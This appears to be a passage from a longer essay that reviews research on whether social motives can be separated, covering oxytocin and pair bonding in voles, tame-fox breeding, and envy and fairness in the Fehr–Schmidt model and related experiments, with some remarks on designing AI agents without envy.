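Oxytocin and vasopressin are closely related hormones that also carry signals in the brain. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) reviews the experiments linking them to bonding. Female voles given oxytocin in the brain come to prefer a male partner over a stranger, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor prevents this. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, seems especially important in females. In males, much of the evidence concerns vasopressin in a neighbouring region, the ventral pallidum, where reducing the number of V1a vasopressin receptors impairs partner preference.

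The signals that *Selectivity and Sociality* links to the rejection of strangers are mostly different.

| Brain region | Linked to forming the bond | Linked to rejecting strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Oxytocin receptors | Dopamine D1 and kappa-opioid receptors |
| Ventral pallidum | Vasopressin V1a receptors | |
| Anterior hypothalamus and amygdala | | Vasopressin and dopamine |

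This suggests that bonding and rejection have partly separate mechanisms, even where they share a brain region. But some interventions affect both. If researchers block a male's V1a receptors before he mates, he doesn't develop a preference for his partner or start attacking strangers. One explanation is that both behaviours need vasopressin. Another is that only the bond needs it, and a male with no bond has no reason to turn strangers away. Blocking the receptors after the bond had formed would help to distinguish these explanations, because only the first clearly predicts that the male would stop attacking strangers but still prefer his partner.

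Natural genetic variation also connects attachment and aggression. *Sex differences in the reward value of familiar mates in prairie voles* reports that males with one variant of the oxytocin receptor gene were much less aggressive than other males, though few voles in the colony carried it. Earlier work had linked the same variant to differences in attachment.

### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

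The drug experiments suggested that voles without working oxytocin receptors would not form pair bonds. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three lines of voles, each with a different mutation in the receptor gene made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The researchers confirmed that a radioactive compound that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in any of the lines, then housed each mutant with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days.

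Berendzen and colleagues were surprised to find that males and females of all three lines huddled more with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles did. They tested one line in a straight arena and the other two in a branched arena, so the result doesn't depend on a single design. The mutants also generally attacked strangers about as much as normal voles did, except that males of one line, Oxtr1, were not significantly more aggressive to strangers than to their partners.

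The mutants also cared for their pups. However, mothers without the receptor had pups that weighed less at weaning, and fewer of their litters survived, although the difference in survival was statistically significant in only one of the two lines tested. The mothers probably had trouble releasing milk. A test of bonding alone would have missed these effects on the young voles. In mice, every pup of a mother without the receptor dies shortly after birth.

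A delay in forming a preference could also go unnoticed after seven days. In a later paper, *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, mutants took longer to develop a partner preference and were friendlier towards strangers. Their attachments seemed less exclusive. However, one of the paper's peer reviewers thought the effects on behaviour were fairly mild and pointed out that the researchers had profiled few animals.

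Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) reported more complicated results in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*. Using the Oxtr1 line, they recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens while the voles met partners and strangers. Because females bond faster than males, they tested females after six hours with a partner and males after five days.

Females without the receptor preferred their partners as strongly as normal females did, even after six hours. But they avoided the strange male and entered his chamber less often, whereas every normal female spent some time side by side with him. So losing the receptor left the females' attachment intact and, if anything, made them more exclusive. However, they had also shown less interest in their partners when they first met, so they may simply have been wary of any unfamiliar male.

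Males showed the opposite pattern at first. Mutant males investigated a new female more than normal males did, and none struck her. Five days later, all ten normal males preferred their partners. Of the nine mutants, five strongly preferred the partner, three strongly preferred the stranger, and one fell in between. With only nine animals, the true proportion of mutant males that prefer the stranger could plausibly be from about 7 to 70 per cent.

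The three stranger-preferring males were no more aggressive to their partners than the other males were. When Long and colleagues separated the pairs and reunited them, these males, like the others, spent more time side by side with their partners than they had at their first meeting. They had apparently kept some affiliation towards a familiar partner while losing the preference for her. It is harder to say whether they had kept their attachment, since they didn't seem to mind which female they were with. How distressed they were during the separation would be better evidence.

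Their brain activity is consistent with this. In normal males and in mutants that preferred their partners, the nucleus accumbens was more active during contact with the partner than with the stranger. In mutants that preferred the stranger, its activity differed little between the two. Among the mutants, the size of this difference strongly predicted how much time a male spent with each female. It did not predict this among normal males, which preferred their partners whether the difference was large or small. Perhaps the receptor that the mutants lack supports normal males' preference in some other way.

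### Friends as well as mates

Prairie voles form lasting preferences for same-sex companions as well as for mates. In *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, Black, Komatsu and colleagues studied these friendships in voles without the oxytocin receptor. They housed each mutant with a same-sex companion from weaning to adulthood. According to The Transmitter's *oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*, the mutants formed new friendships more slowly than normal voles, and their friendships were less stable.

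Normal voles make friends within a day or two and then prefer them to strangers, according to Popular Science's *Love hormone could be key to friendship*. The mutants pressed a lever no differently for access to a friend than for access to a stranger. Lever pressing is better evidence of preference than time spent huddling, because how hard an animal works for company shows how much it wants it. Neuroscience News' *Friendship Chemistry* reports that Annaliese Beery, the neuroscientist who led the work, concluded that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are.

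Meadow voles are promiscuous, and only the mothers raise the young, but they still form preferences for familiar companions of the same sex. Being selective about companions is therefore evidently different from being selective about mates. *Affiliation, Aggression, and Selectivity of Peer Relationships in Meadow and Prairie Voles* compares the two species for this reason. Meadow voles huddle in groups in winter but become intolerant in the summer breeding season.

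### Losing a receptor and never having had it

Berendzen and colleagues consider several explanations for why blocking the receptor with drugs prevented bonding when removing the gene did not. The drugs may have acted on something besides the oxytocin receptor. Oxytocin can also activate a vasopressin receptor, which may be enough for bonding by itself. Or voles that grow up without the oxytocin receptor may develop some other way of forming bonds.

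Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs that development had compensated for the missing oxytocin receptor and found none. The mutants did not produce extra oxytocin or vasopressin, and the vasopressin receptors looked normal in the few animals examined. But the brain could have compensated in many other ways. To test this, the researchers suggest removing the oxytocin receptor from particular brain regions in adult voles, and breeding voles that lack both receptors.

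Some experiments have already reduced the number of oxytocin receptors in adults. Long and colleagues cite work in which doing this in the nucleus accumbens alone disrupted pair bonding. *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior* describes reducing the receptors by up to 40 per cent in one of three brain regions in adult females. Whichever region was targeted, the females lost their normal preference for social contact but moved around as much as before.

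Timing may explain how losing 40 per cent of the receptors in one region could matter more than losing all of them everywhere. A brain that develops without a signal can organise itself to work without it, whereas an adult brain that suddenly loses the signal cannot. Similarly, someone blind from birth usually gets around better than someone who lost their sight last week. The comparison between adult and lifelong receptor loss isn't exact, because the experiment on adults measured general sociability, not attachment to a partner. The mutant females in Long and colleagues' study also avoided strangers, so adult and lifelong losses may even have similar effects on sociability.

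If development does compensate, bonding may depend on the oxytocin receptor in an adult that grew up with it, but not in one that grew up without it. The same could be true of motives. A person who suddenly lost their jealousy might drift away from their partner, while someone who had never been jealous might have learned other ways to keep a relationship going.

### A need for company

The vole experiments mostly concern which companion an animal prefers, which is a separate question from how much it wants company at all. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found two kinds of cells in mice that seem to track the need for company, much as other cells track hunger. Both kinds are in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates many bodily needs.

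"Isolation" cells are active while a mouse is alone and fall silent when it rejoins other mice. Their activity is unpleasant for the mouse and makes it seek company. Without them, isolation no longer has this effect. "Reunion" cells are active when the mouse is back in company. Their activity is pleasant, and stimulating them makes the mouse less interested in further contact. Gentle touch activates the reunion cells, which then inhibit the isolation cells, so a lonely mouse that finds company gradually loses its drive to seek more.

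These cells are a good candidate for the basis of a distinct social drive, and the evidence that they form a separate mechanism is stronger than for most social motives. They respond to isolation and reunion but not to general stress or other physical needs, and changing their activity changes how much company a mouse seeks.

It also suggests that affiliation has more than one part. Suppose the time a vole spends with another animal is its need for company, N, multiplied by how much it values that animal. If N is 10 and the vole values its partner at 6 and a stranger at 2, it spends 60 minutes with the partner and 20 with the stranger. Halving N reduces these times to 30 and 10 minutes, so the vole is much less sociable, but its preference score is still 0.5. If N instead stays at 10 and the vole comes to value both animals at 4, it spends 40 minutes with each. It is then as sociable as at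 the start but no longer prefers its partner. Beery's remark about oxytocin describes something like this second change.

Experiments on ordinary mice can't fully test this idea, because adult mice don't form lasting attachments. An experiment on the same cells in prairie voles would be needed to show whether an animal with no general need for company would still want its partner. It may also be impossible to remove the pain of loneliness and keep the wish for company. The isolation cells motivate the mouse by making solitude unpleasant, so for this drive at least, the pain may produce the wish.

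### Oxytocin in people

Experiments in people usually deliver oxytocin as a nasal spray. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported in 2009 that it increased envy and gloating, and De Dreu and colleagues have reported that it increases favouritism towards one's own group. These findings seem to fit those in the voles, in which closeness to a partner comes with hostility to outsiders. *Sex differences in the reward value of familiar mates in prairie voles* makes this comparison for group favouritism.

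The best-known human finding, that oxytocin makes people more trusting, has failed to replicate, so single studies of its other effects deserve little weight until someone repeats them. The comparison with voles has also become less clear. Among voles without the oxytocin receptor, males were friendlier to unfamiliar females, but females avoided unfamiliar males. If oxytocin always made animals hostile to outsiders, both sexes should have been friendlier to strangers.

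Oxytocin could increase both envy and affection even if the two are separable, because a nasal spray affects several things at once. It could make people pay more attention to others in general, which would strengthen whatever they already felt, whether fondness for a friend or resentment of a rival.

### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that makes people unusually sociable. It affects between 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 20,000 people and results from the loss of about 28 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Many people with it are strongly drawn to others, including strangers. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* (2026) describes this as a combination of heightened friendliness and reduced social anxiety. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* adds that they can approach others indiscriminately and are poorly aware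 of the danger strangers may pose.

This is a single dissociation, and the two changes may not be independent, so it may not show that affiliation can exist without social fear. Most people would probably talk to strangers more if they were less afraid of them. The sociability of people with Williams syndrome could come from reduced fear alone, from a stronger wish for company than other people have, or from both.

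*Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* contrasts two explanations of why people with the syndrome approach strangers. The first involves the amygdala, a brain region that helps people respond to threats. People with the syndrome may not register signs of danger. The second involves the frontal lobes, which help people restrain themselves. People with the syndrome may have the same desire to approach that others have but be unable to inhibit it. As the title indicates, they noticed fearful faces among neutral ones in the usual way. This counts against the simplest version of the amygdala explanation, though someone can notice a frightened face without becoming frightened.

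If the frontal explanation is right, Williams syndrome is a poor example of a changed motive, because the syndrome would change people's control over the motive. They may act on it more than other people do without feeling it more strongly.

Sociability doesn't guarantee good relationships either. People with the syndrome may want friends more than most people do, but they often have difficulty understanding others and keeping up a two-way conversation, which may make friends harder to keep. Most also have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, so it is hard to know how much their sociability contributes to these difficulties.

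Santos, Meyer-Lindenberg and Deruelle reported in 2010 that children with Williams syndrome showed gender stereotypes but not racial ones. This suggests that racial stereotyping depends on social fear and that gender stereotyping does not. The children's gender stereotyping also makes it less likely that they misunderstood the task. But the study was small, and the children differed from others in many ways besides fear. They may have picked up fewer racial stereotypes because they were less afraid of strangers, or because they had learned less about how other people regard different groups. Stereotypes are also beliefs, and someone can hold one without wishing anybody harm. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a person could lose hostility towards outsiders and keep their affection for friends.

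### Tame foxes

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known attempt to breed for a single social trait, tameness in silver foxes. He and his colleagues tested how young foxes reacted to people and bred only from the tamest. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations the foxes had also developed traits nobody had selected for, including tail-wagging, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. Tame foxes also had much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than unselected ones, according to *Being a Dog* (2023).

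Many domestic animals share some of these traits, and biologists call the set the domestication syndrome. A popular explanation involves the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that later forms pigment cells, parts of the skull and part of the adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. If tame animals have slightly fewer or less active neural crest cells, this one change could make them calmer, paler and shorter in the face. Tameness would then be linked to skull shape, although the two have no obvious connection.

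Recent critics doubt that the foxes support this story. Belyaev's animals descended from Canadian farm foxes, not wild ones, and *Being a Dog* says that breeders had already selected the farm foxes for docility over more than 50 generations. *Fear and Foxes* traces part of their ancestry to Prince Edward Island, where farmers wanted foxes that had beautiful fur and would breed in captivity. Some of the supposed effects of selecting for tameness may therefore have been present before Belyaev started.

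Much of the change in the skulls of farm foxes seems to have come before Belyaev began selecting for tameness. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) compared wild foxes, farm foxes not selected for tameness, and Belyaev's tame foxes. The wild foxes differed more from both groups of farm foxes than the farm foxes differed from each other, as Lord and colleagues, the leading critics of the experiment, had argued. The samples were small, however, and the farm foxes had also become more docile over the years, so tameness might still explain some of the earlier change.

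Chance could explain some of the other traits. Suppose that one farm fox in 500 carries a gene variant for white spots, and that one carrier is among the 20 tamest foxes, which are used to found a new line. The share of carriers rises at once from 0.2 per cent to 5 per cent, although the variant does not affect tameness. Breeding several tame lines from different founders would help to rule this out. *The domestication of the larynx* mentions a similar experiment with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness also changed behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. Because the rats were wild-caught, these changes are harder to attribute to earlier breeding by fur farmers.

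*The taming of the neural crest* found that dogs have all the traits of the domestication syndrome, but that most domestic mammals have only some of them. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* (2023) tested whether a dog's pigmentation predicts its cortisol, as it might if both depend on the same cells, and found that it does not. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because breeders have long chosen dogs for their colour, which could have broken up an association that existed when dogs first became tame.

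*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) argues instead that domestic animals resemble one another because domestication disrupted their reproduction in similar ways. For instance, when a farmer chooses which males breed, males gain little by fighting over females, so aggression may decline even if nobody selects against it.

For social motives, the more important problem is that tameness can refer to several traits. The same paper lists definitions that include less fear of humans, less aggression and a weaker response to stress of any kind. It also mentions a proposal that domestic animals are less aggressive because they are more affiliative, perhaps through changes in oxytocin. Belyaev's team chose the foxes that were friendliest to people, which were presumably less afraid, less aggressive and more interested in human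 company. The team may have selected for tail-wagging directly, rather than getting it as a by-product of tameness, since a fox that wags its tail at an experimenter is likely to score well for friendliness.

The experiment therefore can't show whether these motives are separable, because the breeders selected for all of them together. They also scored how the foxes behaved towards people, and a fox that is gentle with people may still be vicious to other foxes. To find out whether fear and aggression can be separated, someone would have to breed one line for low fear and another for low aggression, and measure both traits in each line.

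## Envy and the sense of fairness

Removing a bad motive could also remove a good one that grows out of it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, hopes to copy human social drives into artificial agents without the jealousy. He guesses that the brain circuit behind jealousy and schadenfreude overlaps little with the one behind compassion for friends. But in an early account of the plan, he conjectured that the sense of fairness may develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy. An agent without those reactions might then have no desire of its own for equality. Byrnes said he didn't know whether this was true, and he has since proposed a more specific theory of these drives.

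His "jealousy" covers what psychologists usually call envy, such as a child's objection to getting the smaller slice of cake. Psychologists usually keep "jealousy" for cases where a rival threatens a relationship. In the office described earlier, the conjecture would mean that Anna's pain at Clare's promotion and her belief that the firm should promote people fairly have the same origin.

Envy might be needed only while a sense of fairness is forming, or it might supply the motive to be fair throughout life. If it is needed only during formation, someone who lost their envy at forty would remain fair-minded, but an agent that never had any would not become fair-minded.

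### Is justice envy in disguise?

Sigmund Freud made a similar claim in *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1921). He thought that an older child would like to be rid of a new baby, who takes up the parents' attention. But the parents love the baby too, so the child can't stay hostile without harming itself. It therefore demands that the parents treat all their children alike, so that nobody else can be the favourite either. Freud believed that adults' sense of social justice has the same origin, and that people deny themselves things so that others will have to go without them too.

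People also use this idea to attack redistribution. Frye, in *Is There a Role for Envy in a Liberal Theory?*, describes the long-standing objection that its supporters are motivated by envy. The charge is damaging because envy has a bad reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even some philosophers who are willing to defend jealousy consider envy unacceptable.

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished envy from resentment in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999). People who resent an advantage think it came from injustice or wrongdoing, but people can envy an advantage they consider fair. Rawls accepted that envy sometimes hides behind appeals to justice. But he pointed out that the older child in Freud's account may have an equal claim to its parents' love. If the child is upset because it thinks its parents are ignoring this claim, it already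 has some sense of fairness, so Freud hasn't explained where that sense comes from.

Rawls derived his principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society, and he stipulated that these people feel no envy. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and allow inequalities of wealth only if they benefited the worst off. If the argument works, someone without envy can have good reasons to support a relatively equal society. It doesn't follow that a person or an artificial agent that had never felt envy would care about those reasons.

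Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague and critic, was more suspicious. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he described an envious person as someone who, if they can't have what another person has, would rather the other person not have it either. He distrusted the defence that egalitarians are simply following sound principles, because people are very good at inventing principles to justify their feelings and it is hard to find a good argument for equality as a value in itself. He also thought that people judge their own worth by comparison, so if everyone had the same income they would compare themselves in some other way.

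Rawls hoped that a just society would give people little cause for strong envy. Santana (2023), in *The envy and the justice in the well-ordered society*, reports that Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought this naive. If Dupuy is right, envy can flourish where nothing is unfair, so envy and the sense of fairness are at least not responses to the same thing.

Making an egalitarian rich would test whether she is merely envious. If she wanted equality only because others had more than she did, she should lose interest in it once she has more than they do. If she still wants to share, envy of those above her can't be her present motive, although it may have first led her to care about equality.

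### The Fehr–Schmidt model

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of fairness that treats these two situations separately. Suppose that person i receives x_i and another person, j, receives x_j. The value of this outcome to person i is

U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

If i has less than j, only the α term applies, and i loses α for each unit of the gap. If i has more, only the β term applies, and i loses β for each unit. Economists often call α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. Dislike of having less is disadvantageous inequity aversion, and dislike of having more is advantageous inequity aversion.

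The ultimatum game is a simple way to measure α. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide 10 units of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If the proposer offers 2 and keeps 8, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects the offer if α exceeds 1/3. In general, the responder rejects an offer of s below 5 if α exceeds s/(10 − 2s). This threshold is 1/8 for an offer of 1, 3/4 for an offer of 3, and 2 for an offer of 4.

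To measure β, we can let one person divide the 10 units alone. If she keeps x, where x is at least 5, the outcome is worth

x − β(2x − 10) = 10β + (1 − 2β)x

When β is less than 1/2, her utility rises with x, so she keeps everything, and when β is more than 1/2, it falls as x rises, so she keeps only 5. The model never predicts an amount in between, although people often give away 2 or 3.

Because α and β appear in separate terms, the model allows any combination of the two.

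| α | β | Amount kept when dividing 10 alone | Smallest whole positive offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 |

The third agent, with α = 0 and β = 0.6, is roughly what a designer seeking fairness without envy would want. It shares equally when it divides the money, and it accepts any positive offer when someone else does. If such agents are possible, the conjecture is false for dealings between two parties. Some researchers have trained artificial agents with the α and β terms in their rewards.

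A selfish proposer who knew about this agent would offer it 1 and keep 9, so the agent may need another way to defend itself. Its lack of envy would also affect others. If enough responders reject low offers, even a selfish proposer does best to offer half. People with a high α make low offers risky, which protects those who would have accepted them.

Rearranging the formula shows how the two weights relate to compassion and spite. When i has more than j, the value to i is (1 − β)x_i + βx_j. When i has less, it is (1 + α)x_i − αx_j. So a person with a positive β who is ahead acts as though the other's gain were partly her own, and a person with a positive α who is behind acts as though it were partly her loss. In a two-person game, β may therefore reflect concern for the poorer person rather than a liking for equality, and α may reflect ill will towards the richer one.

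The model also ignores inequality between other people. With more than two people, it averages only the gaps between person i and each of the others. Suppose i has 10 and two other people have 8 and 2. The gaps are 2 and 8, which add up to 10. If the other two have 5 each, the gaps also add up to 10, so i is indifferent between the two outcomes, whatever the values of α and β. A judge or teacher who felt this way would seem to lack a sense of fairness. Byrnes worried about an agent that didn't care about equality in the world, and most of the world's inequality is between other people. Showing that β can exist without α would therefore answer only part of his worry.

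### Measuring both weights in the same people

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that everyone minds having less than others (α) at least as much as having more (β). They also assumed that people with a high α tend to have a high β. They could not check either assumption because their data on different games came from different people.

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010), 72 students played four games, including two designed to measure α and β. The students learned nothing about one another's choices until the end, when the experimenters picked one game at random and paid them according to its results.

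For α, the students said which of 21 possible divisions of £20 they would accept in the ultimatum game. For β, they chose 21 times between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and both getting an equal amount, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. For example, a student who switched to the equal outcome at £12 each was willing to give up £8 but not £9. The researchers couldn't calculate a single value from the choices of eleven students, which left 61.

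The correlation between α and β was −0.03 (p = 0.82). In 23 of the 61 students, β was larger than α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. By these measures, those students cared more about not having too much than about not having too little. This would be unexpected if concern about having more were merely an extension of envy.

The result is not decisive. With 61 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, and errors in measuring the two weights would make any real correlation look smaller. The students' weights did not predict their choices in the other games well, which suggests that these errors were large. The model predicts that a student whose β is above 0.5 will offer half in the ultimatum game. Of the 33 such students, 18 did so, compared with 11 of the 26 whose β was lower. In another game, where students could contribute to a common fund,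 the model predicts that those with a β below 0.3 will contribute nothing, but 13 of 20 contributed something. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person.

The ultimatum game also may not measure envy. A student who rejects £4 out of £20 may be angry with the proposer for being mean. Moncrieff and Lienard (2023), in *From Envy to Radicalization*, argue that we should expect anger or hatred rather than envy when someone has clearly wronged us, whereas envy can arise even if the better-off person has done nothing. By this standard, many people who reject low offers are not envious. A high α would then partly reflect a sense of fairness in its own right, which would make its lack of correlation with β more surprising.

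The measure of β has a similar problem. Someone who gives up £8 so that both people get £12 may dislike inequality, or may just think that £12 matters a lot to a person who would otherwise get nothing. Two of the 61 students preferred both people getting nothing to getting £20 themselves while the other person got nothing. Compassion evidently wasn't their motive, since the other person gained nothing from their sacrifice. For most of the rest, the game can't distinguish compassion from fairness.

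The students' behaviour confirmed that rejections protect people. Responders rejected low offers so often that a proposer who cared only about money would have earned the most, on average, by offering half. Removing α from everyone might therefore make outcomes less equal even if each person remained as willing to share, because selfish people would no longer have a reason to make fair offers.

### Children in seven societies

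If fairness grows out of envy, children should object to having less before they object to having more. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair sat opposite each other, and an experimenter set out some treats for each. One child decided whether both got their treats or neither did. The other child had no say, and so gave the first no reason to be angry.

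In some trials, each child had one treat. In the others, one child had four treats and the other had one. Some of the deciding children had the smaller share in these unequal trials, and the rest had the larger. If children rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones, they were giving up their own treats to avoid inequality.

In all seven societies, children came to reject having less. This started at 4 to 6 years old in the United States and Canada, but not until about 10 in the Mexican sample of Maya children from a small village. Children also came to reject having more in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and this started several years later. *Distinct role of the right temporoparietal junction in advantageous and disadvantageous inequity* cites reports that capuchin monkeys, macaques, dogs and birds also object to having less than another animal,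 but says chimpanzees are the only nonhuman animals that have been seen to object to having more.

All this is what we would expect if objecting to having more grew out of objecting to having less. But the fact that one reaction appears before the other is only weak evidence that it produces the other. Children also walk before they read, and we don't infer that reading grows out of walking. A more direct test would follow individual children to see whether those who never object to having less still come to object to having more. Blake and colleagues couldn't do this because each child in their study faced only one kind of inequality.

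A child also gives up only one treat by rejecting the smaller share, but four by rejecting the larger one. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting one treat when the other child gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child rejects it if α exceeds 1/3. Accepting four when the other gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so a child rejects it only if β exceeds 4/3. That threshold is four times as high, and it is above the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt set for β on the assumption that nobody throws away money just to reduce their own advantage. A child with both weights equal to 0.5 would reject having less and accept having more. A child with a β of 0.6 would also accept having more, even though the same child would share ten treats equally. The children in the other four societies may well have disliked having more, but not enough to give up four treats.

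The children who did reject having more can't have been acting from simple compassion, because they also deprived the other child of a treat. Blake and colleagues suggest that these children had absorbed a norm of equality or wanted to look like good partners. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have promoted such a norm. If a norm is the explanation, people may learn largely from their culture to object to having more, and an agent without envy might be able to learn the same thing. It would still need a reason to follow the norm, such as wanting other people's approval.

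The early objection to having less may not be about fairness either. A child who rejects a smaller share gives something up and prevents another child from getting ahead, which fits the definition of spite. Blake and colleagues consider both explanations and suggest that if the motive is status, children should start rejecting smaller shares at a younger age where childhood is more competitive. They also suggest that a close-knit village may have less competition and envy, which would explain why the Maya children started later. But the Maya were only one of the seven societies studied, and they differed from the others in many ways.

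### Guilt and the two weights

An experiment that changes one weight but not the other would be better evidence than a correlation. In *Distinguishing neural correlates of context-dependent advantageous- and disadvantageous-inequity aversion* (2018), Gao, Yu and colleagues tried to change people's attitudes to inequality by making them feel guilty. They ran three experiments at Peking University, with 37, 28 and 34 participants.

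In each round, either the participant or a partner estimated a number of dots. If the answer was wrong, the partner had a 50 per cent chance of receiving a painful stimulus. The participant then divided some money between the two of them. Guilt should be strongest when the participant's mistake has hurt the partner. The researchers compared these rounds with those in which the partner's own mistake led to the pain and those in which nobody was hurt.

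Guilt strengthened participants' aversion to having more than their partner (β) and weakened their aversion to having less (α), so this intervention was not selective. The paper uses α and β the other way round.

There may even have been only one change. In the rearranged formula, someone who starts to care more about a partner's payoff has a higher β when ahead and a lower α when behind. Gao and colleagues reject this explanation because the Fehr–Schmidt model fitted the choices better than six alternatives. A single change should also have lowered α most in the participants whose β rose most, but the researchers found correlations between the two changes of −0.02 in the second experiment and −0.15 in the third, neither statistically significant. However, each experiment had about 30 people, and they had to estimate the change in each weight from four conditions, so they could easily have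 missed a moderate link.

In the third experiment, participants made their choices in a brain scanner. Guilt's effect on the response to having more appeared in the front of the left insula and in two prefrontal regions involved in self-control and in thinking about other people's minds. The insula is a fold of cortex that responds to bodily feelings, among other things. Guilt's effect on the response to having less appeared in the back of the left insula. No region passed the statistical threshold for both effects.

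By Barrett and Kurzban's reasoning, separate regions are fairly good evidence of separate systems. But Gao and colleagues warn that their results don't prove this, because a shared region may have narrowly missed the threshold, and the same brain area can carry two patterns that their method wouldn't detect. An earlier paper, *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* (Güroğlu, Will and Crone, 2014), did report shared activity in the front of the insula and two other regions when people chose an unequal division, whoever benefited from it. Gao and colleagues object that such designs don't separate the inequality of an outcome from the amounts of money each person receives.

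People's dislike of having more also depends on whether they are responsible for it. In *Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist*, participants seemed to dislike having more when they could decide the division, but to prefer it when they couldn't. If this is typical, β measures something closer to reluctance to treat someone badly than to a desire for equality. An agent with that reluctance might share its own money fairly but be content with an inequality that someone else created in its favour.

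One small piece of evidence about fairness between other people favours Byrnes's conjecture. Gao and colleagues mention a study by Hsu and others in which participants divided resources between third parties. Activity towards the back of the insula reflected the participants' aversion to inequality, and Gao's team found the response to having less than someone else in the same area. A disinterested sense of fairness may therefore draw on the same reactions as envy. But other researchers have found activity in this area during tasks as different as understanding language and choosing between rewards now and later, so the overlap is only weak evidence.

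A behavioural test would be more useful. Researchers could find people who accept very low offers, check that they aren't desperate for the money, and see how much they would pay to prevent an unfair division between two strangers. If they paid as much as other people, an adult's sense of fairness would not depend on envy. To learn whether envy is needed for it to develop, the researchers would have to start with young children.

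### Benign and malicious envy

Envy may consist of separable parts, in which case a designer could remove only the harmful ones. Some languages have two words for it. In Dutch, *benijden* means to envy someone and want the same for oneself, while *afgunst* includes a wish that the other person would lose what they have. In 2009 the psychologist Niels van de Ven and colleagues reported that people's descriptions of their own envy fell into these two groups even in the United States and Spain, where one word covers both. They call the first kind benign envy and the second malicious envy.

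If Anna's envy of Clare is benign, she signs up for a management course. If it is malicious, she hopes that Clare will fail. The Fehr–Schmidt model can't tell these apart. When i is behind, the formula (1 + α)x_i − αx_j makes i both keener to gain and keener for j to lose, and one number controls both. We could replace it with two:

U_i = (1 + a)x_i − m × x_j

Let a be the strength of benign envy and m the strength of malicious envy. If a is 0.5 and m is 0, Anna works harder than she would if Clare had not been promoted, but she wouldn't give up anything to harm Clare. In the ultimatum game, she would accept every positive offer. A responder can only reduce the gap by rejecting the offer, which leaves both players with nothing, so the game can detect malicious envy but not benign envy. The students with an α of zero in the study by Blanco and colleagues may have felt strong benign envy.

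Yochi Cohen-Charash and Elliott Larson argued in 2017 that envy is one emotion rather than two, and that psychologists had confused it with its consequences. On their view, the same pain at another's advantage may lead someone to work harder or to harm the other person, depending on the circumstances. Fear can likewise make people run or freeze, and we don't conclude that there are two kinds of fear.

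Jens Lange, Aaron Weidman and Jan Crusius proposed a compromise in 2018. They found that benign and malicious envy were distinct but both associated with the pain of falling short of someone else. Combining the results of earlier studies, they also found that schadenfreude was associated with malicious envy but not with benign envy. This matters for Anna, who both envied Clare and enjoyed Clare's poor presentation. If envy always led to schadenfreude, Anna would have to lose both or keep both.

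If they are right, removing the pain would remove both kinds of envy, as setting V to zero removed both attachment and jealousy in the earlier model. Lowering m alone would remove only the malicious kind, but nobody has shown that we can lower m by itself. People may feel benign envy when they think they can catch up and malicious envy when they don't, in which case their beliefs would explain the difference.

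The philosopher Sara Protasi classifies envy by whether people care more about the thing they lack or about the person who has it, and by whether they think they can get it themselves.

| | Thinks they can get it | Thinks they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Cares more about the thing | Emulative envy | Inert envy |
| Cares more about the person who has it | Aggressive envy | Spiteful envy |

Emulative envy leads people to improve themselves, and inert envy leads them to sulk. People with aggressive envy try to take what the other person has, while people with spiteful envy try to spoil it. If Anna learned that the firm would never promote her, her emulative envy might turn into inert envy without any change in what she wanted. An agent that had shown only emulative envy could change in the same way when it first faced a goal it couldn't reach. To rule out aggressive and spiteful envy, a designer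 would have to change what the agent cares about, not just keep it hopeful.

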